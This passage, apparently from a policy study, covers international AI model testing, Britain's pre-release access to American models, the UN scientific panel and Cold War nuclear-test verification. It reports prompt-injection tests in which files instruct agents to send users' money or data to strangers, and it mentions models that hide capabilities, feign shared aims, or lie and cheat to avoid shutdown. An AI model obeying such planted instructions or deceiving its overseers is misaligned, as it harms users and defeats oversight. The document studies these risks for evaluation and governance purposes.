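The three allied institutes resolved their discrepancy because they met every week and let each other see their code. If Beijing had reported 90% for a model and Washington 96%, each might have suspected the other of hiding something. The exchange of best practices that Bessent has described would tell each government what the other's testers intend to do, but it probably would not have uncovered a flaw in how one program reads answers, because the team that wrote the program didn't know about the flaw. Singapore AISI reports that the members discussed registering their methods before a test and agreeing on how to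 report negative results.

### Safety tests in several languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The tests were conversations. A language model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked its grades.

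The pass rate was about 99% for the best combinations of model and risk. Models did worst against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. The organisers also realised that their human checkers, who had the judge's verdicts close at hand, might have been swayed by them. In the next exercise they kept the verdicts on a separate sheet and used two judges instead of one.

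### Agents that leak and defraud

Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise. The results came out in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. This time the institutes tested agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking.

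Singapore's strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agent passed if it sent neither. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to get wrong. For example, an agent asked to post tweets from a file passed if it left out a password that one of the tweets contained.

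The organisers took most tasks from public datasets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. All the tools, from email to bank transfers, were simulated. Singapore ran the tests and sent out the results with grading instructions. Teams from Australia, Japan and South Korea checked the grading of the English results. Those three teams and the ones from Canada, France, Kenya and Singapore also translated the material and graded the results in languages they knew.

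The report doesn't name the models. Model A, a large closed one, passed 33% to 57% of tasks depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B, a smaller open one, averaged 23%. Even the best of these results was below the result for the worst category in the second exercise. The drop in pass rates is large enough to take seriously, but the two exercises used different models and topics, so they don't measure exactly how much riskier agents are than chatbots.

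Differences between languages are harder to interpret. A 46% pass rate on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the organisers ran each combination of model and language only once. The French team reports a pass rate for Model A of 51% in French and 60% in English, but the Canadian team reports 57.1% for English. The size of the gap between French and English is therefore uncertain, and the gap could be due to chance.

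A low pass rate can also reflect incompetence as well as danger, because agents that couldn't operate their tools failed the tasks that were easy to get wrong. In tests with planted instructions, incompetence had the opposite effect, and agents passed if they were unable to carry out the attacker's instructions. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, found that Model B's rate of leaking sensitive information was eight points lower in Farsi than in English. The team doubts that the model was more careful in Farsi, since agents often began harmful tasks in Farsi but failed to finish them, whereas in English they completed them. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

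### Translators and automated judges

Translating a conversation is fairly simple, but translating a test for an agent is harder because the agent's tools are computer code. For example, a task might ask an agent to email a customer called Sara. If the translator writes her name in Persian script in the task but leaves it in Latin letters in the simulated address book, the agent will search for her and find nobody, and the test will record a failure unrelated to safety. Seah and colleagues found such mismatches even though people had reviewed the translations by hand, and concluded that uneven translation made their comparisons between languages less reliable.

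Translating a task literally can also make it less realistic. Kenya's fraud tasks mentioned M-Pesa, the mobile payment service that many Kenyans use. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced it with Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise. This made the task more realistic but slightly different, so a gap between the Kiswahili and Hindi scores may partly reflect that difference.

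The automated judges caused more trouble. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judge disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks on average, and the other on about 28%. If all of the first judge's errors were lenient, a model with a true pass rate of 46% would seem to pass 69% of the time. The actual distortion was smaller because the judges were sometimes too strict, but in most languages they were too lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. They also tended to pass agents that started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question.

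The automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They graded Mandarin responses more strictly than the human graders did. So if an American and a Chinese institute both relied on an automated judge, they could find the same model safer in English than in Mandarin merely because the judge graded English responses more leniently.

The human graders also disagreed with one another about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and some were much more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues recommend that testers decide before the test how to grade such cases. They also recommend reporting each type of task separately, because an agent should refuse a request for a fake passport but not a request to post tweets.

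### What changed the hacking scores

In the British-led strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, and teams from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The tests consisted of 119 exercises in which an agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of characters. Forty came from Cybench, a benchmark written for professionals, and 79 came from an easier one called Intercode.

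All three institutes began with the same set-up, which gave each agent ten attempts at every exercise, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python programs. The institutes then changed one thing at a time to see how each change affected the scores.

| What the testers changed or found | Effect |
|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | Model E solved 10.5% on Cybench and 67.5% on Intercode |
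| Randomness of the model's output | High settings lowered Model E's scores but barely affected Model F's |
| Token budget, doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell up to about five attempts, then levelled off |
| Wording of the instructions | No significant effect |
| Removal of one tool | No significant effect overall, because agents found ways around it |
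| Faults in the test computers | Signs of a fault in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's |

Two tests can use the same temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and still differ. At a low temperature a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely words more often. When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's actions became far more varied and its average score fell by about 39%. Model F was more stable, probably because its set-up included two other settings that stop a model from choosing very unlikely words. A temperature of 1.0 therefore had a different effect on each model, and a laboratory that recorded only the temperature could not have reproduced the result.

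The report's detailed analysis attributes the decline to Model E, but its summary attributes it to Model F, and UK AISI repeats the summary's version on its website. The two names are probably swapped in the summary, since the analysis includes the measurements.

Model E used up its whole token budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the budget hardly helped because the agent was mostly repeating itself. In more than half of all its attempts, it wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row. Both models' gains had mostly levelled off before 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make better use of a large budget, so a limit that was ample in 2025 might lead testers to badly underestimate a 2026 model. They advise testers to try several limits on a comparable model first, then set the limit beyond the point where more tokens stop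 helping.

The institutes found the faults by searching and reading the transcripts. One exercise told the agent to open a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and this error ruined four of ten attempts. Another required a file from the internet that opened in a web browser but not from the test computer, and both agents failed it all ten times. A stronger agent might have worked around some of these faults, so the scores could be too low by an unknown amount.

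The 2024 exercise found that small differences in method can change scores by several points, but the 2025 testers were surprised that most settings made little difference. The models and tasks were different, but I think the results also differed because the institutes shared much of their code in 2025. They tested only the variations they had thought of, while much of the error in both years came from unintended mistakes, such as a program that misread answers or a wrong file name. Governments that want comparable scores would therefore do better to exchange working code and some transcripts than a long list of settings. The evidence is thin because the 2025 strand covered only two models and two alternative sets of instructions.

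### From exercises to written guidance

Since the third exercise, the members have mainly tried to record where they agree. In February 2026 they published shared principles, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Under these principles, evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report the uncertainty of each result, and say how hard they tried to get the model's best performance. The members had not agreed on how much information evaluators should share when a test touches on dangerous capabilities.

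The Network (NAAIMES) published its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July, when its members met in Seoul. The guidance addresses the problem that the American and British teams met in 2024. Under it, testers should score every model the same way, but they may vary the instructions and settings if they want to find out the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. By this standard, both the British and the American scores for Llama were legitimate, but nobody should have compared them without knowing what each team was trying to measure. The guidance also tells evaluators to check an automated judge against human graders on a representative sample.

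It leaves out the tests that matter most for an agreement on dangerous AI: tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members intend to work on agents next. Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators disclose their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and the tricks that defeat safeguards.

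None of this work gives a member the right of access to a new model. Each government depends on its own relations with the developers for that access. In September 2026, Britain learned how much those relations depended on the US government.

### The request to withhold models from Britain

UK AISI tests models from the main American developers before release because the developers agree to it. The institute was founded in 2023 and is the best-funded government body of its kind. It had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but it had not seen Claude Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched the model on 1 September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside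 the United States had access.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that Politico relied on two unnamed people, one of them a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

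According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official gave two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it let partners have the models, and the companies were American. The official also said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

The first reason makes sense for a model that can find flaws in widely used software, because operators of American networks could install fixes before more people learned of the flaws. But British hospitals may use the same software, and a delay would leave them exposed for longer. Two British government pilots used frontier models for this kind of defence and found more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

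The US government had asked for British access to be delayed, not banned, but a delay can have the same result. If American officials used all 30 days of early access that Trump's June order provides for, and the company released the model the next day, British testers would not see it before the public did.

### How good the evidence is

The evidence that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute is solid, because de Zoete confirmed it in writing. Anthropic also announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model. The evidence for the White House request comes from press reports. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, Anthropic would not discuss the story, and the White House did not immediately respond.

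It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic's decision. Politico presents the company as having complied, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the story appeared, and the date of the request is not public. Anthropic's announcement offers some support for a connection. The Greek-language enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. That suggests Washington had a say in who received the model, whether or not it had already singled out the British institute. British officials gave the Financial Times a different explanation, a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

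The claim that this was standing policy is also hard to assess, because the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. Either American officials had finished their own review first, which would fit the official's account, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

### Britain's response and the reversal

The British government avoided a public quarrel. It stressed that the institute was still working closely with Washington and the companies, and said that no country could tackle the risks alone. The dispute came at an awkward time for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week to present Britain, the next chair of the G20, as an impartial mediator between countries on AI. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards, but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

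On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph, which broke the news, reported that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked. He said he was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he did not say that it had received Mythos 5.1. The evidence for the reversal is the Telegraph's report and Narayan's speech.

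For about three weeks after the story broke, Britain's AI evaluator, the best-funded of any government's, did not know whether it would see the next important American models. It still had its staff, its methods and its good relations with the companies, but a request from the US government had been enough to put its access in doubt. The companies could in theory have refused, but they would have risked angering a government that had already restricted foreign access to Mythos in June.

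The British institute had less access to an ally's best model than to a rival's. Once the Chinese maker of Kimi K3 published the weights, the institute could download the model and run it without asking anyone. To test a closed model, an evaluator abroad needs the developer's consent and, as Britain discovered, at least the tolerance of the government where the developer is based.

A binding agreement with Washington might give Britain more secure access, but Narayan did not announce one. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit describes the restored access as preferential, so the Network's other members may have to persuade Washington to give them access too.

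## The United Nations scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

Most governments have no testers who could use early access to a model, so they depend on published evidence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses that evidence for them, as does the international group that writes the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned. Neither group tests models. Yoshua Bengio leads the report group and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

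### A panel the United States voted against

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Member states had approved the idea in 2024 as part of a wider agreement on digital technology. The panel must publish a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may add short briefs on single topics. It summarises existing research and does not recommend policies.

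The Assembly's resolution also bars the panel from examining military matters. The panel can study whether an AI model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it helps an army make one. It also may not examine the subjects of the Lima summit's statement on nuclear weapons or the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office) reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 names to the General Assembly. The members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each. They serve in a personal capacity until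 February 2029 and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Inquirer. The United States had asked for the recorded vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Its delegate argued that the UN was overstepping its mandate. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote, the United Nations record shows.

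Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries asked for a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and for a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries refused any channel for government influence. The United States voted against the panel even though it had the independence from governments that rich countries had demanded.

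The Assembly gave the panel no new money. When a journalist asked Guterres how the United Nations, which was short of cash, would pay for it, he said he had no doubt funding would turn up. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, have since contributed. Neither the United States nor China is on the list of donors.

### What forty experts could agree on

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ressa told reporters at the United Nations that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. The report covers seven areas, with topics ranging from crop forecasting to AI toys, so only a few of its 58 pages deal with the risks of frontier models.

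On evaluation, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worries most about who does the testing. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. They also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a release, and no outsider verifies that they apply them. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outside experts assess by common standards.

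The panel also thinks evaluators often test the wrong thing, and wants them to assess the whole system that people will use, including the model's tools, surroundings and users. A model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently once a company connects it to staff email and a payment system. Testing agents one at a time also can't reveal what happens when many interact. The agents that broke into Hugging Face later in July acted together, and a test of any one of them might not have predicted the break-in.

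In one promising method, researchers record a model's internal activity while it answers questions, then train a second program to recognise the patterns that accompany dishonest answers. If it works, the method could catch a model that gives reassuring answers because it has detected a test. But it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on a closed model only if the developer gives them much deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

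The panel says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that existing oversight can't adequately handle models that pretend to share their developers' aims or hide what they can do. It also says that AI increasingly helps to build AI. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a minimum because models have since improved. Some forecasters expect AI's help to speed up progress further, which would leave less time to work out how to control the resulting systems.

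The evidence behind these findings is uneven. The panel cites a 2015 paper, written years before models like today's, to support its claim that methods of control remain underdeveloped. It cites a 2024 survey on models that lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. The incidents that developers have disclosed since July support the panel's concern better than either source, but they came too late for the report.

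The report also makes it hard to tell how far the panel's members disagreed. Its section on the economy gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, but it gives no such range for loss of control. Ressa explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and called the result "the minimum we all agree on". Sceptical officials therefore can't easily dismiss the report as the work of alarmists, since its 40 authors included two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. But the report doesn't show how many members fear something worse.

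The panel calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic". That is a fair description of their powers, since CAISI can't stop a release and British access to new models turned out to depend on the White House. It seems too harsh for their methods, because CAISI and UK AISI already run careful tests. The panel also says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models.

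### From the panel to Geneva

Guterres released the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on a Wednesday. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva the following Monday, so delegations had three working days to read the report. The Dialogue is the UN's new annual meeting on AI policy, and the panel's reports are meant to give it a common set of facts. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page offers the summary in all six official UN languages, including Chinese, but the full text only in English and French.

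At the launch, just after Washington had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence. Ressa said recommendations would be made in Geneva, with governments taking part.

The Dialogue was poorly placed to prescribe much, because it lasted two days, 6 and 7 July, and covered all of AI policy outside the military. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, helped lead the Dialogue's session on safety. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she set a modest standard for the Dialogue, writing that one measure of success would be a shared commitment to building scientific consensus. The passages on AI that the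 United States and China published in September mention neither the panel nor the Dialogue.

The panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and to accept new tasks from member states. In principle, governments can therefore ask a question one summer and get an answer the next year. The first test will come in May 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York and the panel presents a fuller report.

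### The International AI Safety Report

The safety report is older and narrower. Britain commissioned it from Bengio after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers only general-purpose AI, mainly what such systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can reduce those risks.

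Independent researchers write the International AI Safety Report, and they and Bengio decide what goes into it. Governments take part through an advisory panel. For the first edition, about 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated a member. Panel members comment on drafts but can't veto any of the text. If a country objected to a passage on open models, the writers would have to consider the objection but could keep the passage.

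Both the United States and China supported the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written while Biden was president. Andrew Yao of CnAISDA was one of its senior advisers, alongside several American professors. China also backed the 2026 edition, but the United States declined to. The report is a British project, so American opposition to international assessments extends beyond the UN.

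The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement more openly than the UN panel does. Its 2025 edition reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others see it as fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This tells ministers roughly how the experts are divided, but it also lets governments choose the opinion that suits them, which is harder with a single agreed finding.

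The two reports overlap a good deal. The UN panel cites the 2026 safety report for some of its most important claims, including that developers' goodwill is the main assurance of safety and that policymakers may have to act before the evidence is complete. The reports' agreement on these points is therefore not independent confirmation.

### The climate panel as a model

People who design scientific bodies for AI often use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. The IPCC has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Like the two AI groups, it summarises other people's research. It differs from them in how governments approve its work, how quickly it works and how much its authors depend on companies for data.

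| Point | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Governments approve the summary line by line | None | Governments' nominees comment, but the writers decide |
| Speed | Six to seven years per cycle | One report a year, plus briefs | About one report a year, plus updates |
| Access to company data | Rarely essential, because scientists can measure the climate themselves | Only what companies publish or choose to share | Only what companies publish or choose to share |

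In the IPCC's approval sessions, delegates go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence until no government objects. The scientists remain responsible for the evidence, but a single delegation can hold up a sentence for hours or get it softened. In return, a government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

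An AI report would probably fare worse under these rules. American delegates might contest a passage on the concentration of computing power in their country, and Chinese delegates might contest one on AI surveillance. Before the Assembly had settled the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which a separate advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes. A government that rejected a finding could have its objection printed there without weakening the main text. The Assembly did not adopt this idea, and the United States could formally register its dissent only by voting against the whole panel.

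An AI assessment produced at the IPCC's pace would be out of date by the time it was published. If experts had begun one when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they would finish it in late 2028 or 2029. Even the yearly reports may be too slow, because a developer can release several models between them. The International AI Safety Report added two short updates in late 2025 for this reason. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs, but the first subjects it has named include the environment, child safety, courts and financial markets, not agents that escape their test environments. The Oxford proposal called for working groups to report every six months and whenever something urgent came up.

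Working faster also leaves less time for review. The IPCC's long cycles let outside experts review several drafts, whereas the UN panel wrote its first report in about six weeks. Its briefs will receive less scrutiny than its annual reports. Giving up some review for speed is probably worthwhile for a warning about a new kind of cyberattack, because a rough answer within a month is more useful than a polished one after the attackers have moved on. It is less worthwhile for questions such as AI's effect on jobs, where the evidence builds up slowly.

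The IPCC is least useful as a model for the UN panel when it comes to data. Climate scientists don't have to trust an oil company's figures, because they can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but panel members can't rerun a developer's internal tests. The panel's account of Claude Mythos, for instance, relies on Anthropic's own announcement and an article by Firefox's developers. The Firefox figures are fairly strong evidence that the model found real flaws, because they come from people who had to fix the bugs. But they don't show how often the model failed or what Anthropic left out.

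Developers could give the two groups confidential data, but neither group can demand it. The UN panel suggests giving trusted evaluators deeper access to closed models. The panel could then summarise their findings without seeing the models itself, much as the IPCC uses other scientists' measurements.

### Independence, duplication and American opposition

Some critics doubt that the UN panel is as independent as it claims. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not shown how it understands or protects its independence. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and says the founding resolution did not explain how the panel would set its own rules. The preliminary report lists each member's country but not their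 employer, so readers can't identify the four from it. The members' promise to take no instructions doesn't fully resolve the concern, because an employee may avoid criticising their company without being told to. Publishing members' employers and financial interests next to their names would be an easy improvement.

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Salvaggio objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. A similar omission could matter in incident reports. "An agent broke into a hospital" and "a company gave an agent internet access, and it broke into a hospital" describe the same event, but investigators can learn whom to question only from the second. Bengio made much the same point at the launch, saying that humans develop the technology under rules and incentives that society can change.

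The charge of duplication is partly fair, because one man leads both groups and one report cites the other. Finlay writes that the main efforts, including the safety report, a list of research priorities drawn up in Singapore and a forthcoming safety report from developing countries, have been "largely moving in isolation". The best defence of the UN panel is that it reaches governments the others miss. The panel cites UN trade officials who say that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Officials in those countries may care more about whether a medical chatbot works in Tigrinya than about whether a frontier model can hack a browser, and the safety report has less to offer them.

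American opposition is the most serious problem, because most frontier developers are American. Ressa replies that a report without recommendations is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". She has a point, since the panel can't give orders and a government can use its findings without accepting its authority. But the members touched on policy when they called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The suggestion is mild, but the UN coordinates the panel's secretariat, and Kratsios could easily see the suggestion as part of the drift towards global governance that he has warned against.

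Beijing has been much friendlier. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) included Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm. An analysis from Fudan University praised the experts for agreeing on so much so quickly, and called the report a template for the Dialogue. But China gives up little by supporting the panel, which can't inspect a Chinese laboratory or ask for its test results. The panel's ban on military subjects also protects both Chinese and American secrets.

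Finlay would link the panel to the International Network, so that the institutes that test models and the scientists who assess the evidence could agree on what to measure. For example, the panel might identify the claims about agents that rest on the weakest evidence, and the institutes could test those claims in their next joint exercise. Because China is outside the Network, this would connect the panel to American testers but not Chinese ones. Washington might still refuse to let CAISI take part in anything associated with the UN, but it can't stop the panel from citing CAISI's published reports.

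## How the United States and the Soviet Union learned to measure each other's nuclear tests

The UN panel's members can't rerun a developer's tests, and Chinese testers can't run the best American models. American seismologists in the Cold War were better placed, because they could record Soviet nuclear explosions from other countries. They still argued for years about how large those explosions were, and the US government accused the Soviet Union of cheating partly because of this uncertainty. The two governments settled most of the technical question in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site.

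### Treaties that avoided the hard part

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts. Their governments wanted to know whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. The experts proposed a worldwide network of more than 160 stations, which they thought could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons. Treaty negotiations opened that October.

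The experts' agreement did not last. New American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. American physicists also worked out that a tester could muffle an explosion in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. Both findings strengthened the case for inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow regarded as a cover for spying. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

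The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly easily, but not underground. The number of tests did not fall afterwards, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Once both had ratified the treaty, they would exchange geological data and the yields of two explosions from each distinct testing area, so that each side could calibrate its instruments. But the US Senate did not ratify it, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. This held up the exchange, which might have improved those measurements. Critics also pointed out that the treaty gave neither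 side a way to check the yields the other declared. Both governments said they would observe the limit anyway.

### From a wiggle on paper to a number of kilotons

Detecting the explosions was relatively easy. An array of seismometers in Norway recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times stronger than the background noise. Seismologists then had to rule out an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces a different mix of waves. Seismologists could dismiss over 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union from their depth and location alone.

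To estimate the yield, seismologists measured the size of a particular wave, corrected it for distance and expressed it as a magnitude *m*. Each additional unit of magnitude means a wave ten times larger. They then used a formula that connects magnitude with the yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*.

The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at a given site, and *b* describes how quickly magnitude rises with yield. To find the constants, seismologists need explosions whose yields they already know. Evernden and Marsh (1987) note that the United States had declassified enough yields for scientists to find them accurately for Nevada. American scientists had almost no yield figures for Soviet tests.

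Nevada's constants don't work in Kazakhstan, where the main Soviet test site was. Hot and possibly partly molten rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits it well. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give formulas that other seismologists had published for the two sites:

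Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

The first formula gives a magnitude of 6.08 for a 150-kiloton Soviet test. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67, which is a yield of 467 kilotons. The table gives the same calculation for smaller tests.

| True yield in Kazakhstan | Magnitude | Yield according to Nevada's constants |
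|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 38 kilotons |
| 50 kilotons | 5.72 | 169 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 467 kilotons |

On Nevada's constants, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would have seemed to break the treaty.

This effect had already caused a dispute in 1960. The Soviet delegation in Geneva reported that an underground blast of 660 tons of chemical explosive in Kyrgyzstan had produced the same signal as a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, one of the American physicists who had proposed decoupling, refused to believe it without confirming details. If the Kazakhstan formula held at the Kyrgyz site, the blast was equivalent to a Nevada test of about three kilotons, so the Soviet figure may have been too high. But the effect was real, and Khalturin and colleagues consider the report understandable now that seismologists know about the difference between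 the test sites.

By the 1980s American analysts knew about the difference too, and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, but they disagreed about how large it should be. Some seismic waves travel along the Earth's surface and mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada, and a comparison with these waves suggested a correction of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Scientific panels repeatedly told the government that its correction was too small, and the government raised it several times. If analysts subtracted just 0.1 too little and then used the Nevada formula, they overestimated every yield by a third, so a legal test of 150 kilotons looked like one of about 200.

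### A "likely violation"

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. The administration presumably drew on secret intelligence as well as seismic evidence, but a Defense Intelligence Agency review panel considered seismic evidence the most reliable. The Office of Technology Assessment examined the seismic evidence and found that it did not support the charge.

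Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, roughly the same number came out above the limit. This doesn't mean that both countries cheated, because random error will put about half the estimates for tests at exactly 150 kilotons above the limit. With a correction of 0.35, the six largest Soviet explosions at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons, or 150 when analysts also used surface waves.

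The accusers also argued that the largest explosions at the site had become noticeably bigger about two years after the two countries signed the treaty, which suggested that the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then ignored it. But Soviet testers might have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site. The Soviet government had also offered to let Americans calibrate the Kazakhstan site. A government that had cheated would have had good reason not to offer this, because calibration would improve the estimates of past tests as well as future ones.

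The dispute depended on the difference between random and systematic error. American officials said their estimates were accurate to a factor of two, meaning that if the best estimate was 150 kilotons, there was a 95 percent chance that the true yield was between 75 and 300. Seismologists can reduce random error by combining independent methods. If *n* methods each have an uncertainty factor *F*, the combined factor is *F* raised to the power 1/√*n*, so three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5. Combining methods doesn't remove a systematic error, such as one caused by a wrong assumption about the rock that all three share. Seismologists could reliably correct that error only with an explosion of known yield.

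### Scientists at the test sites

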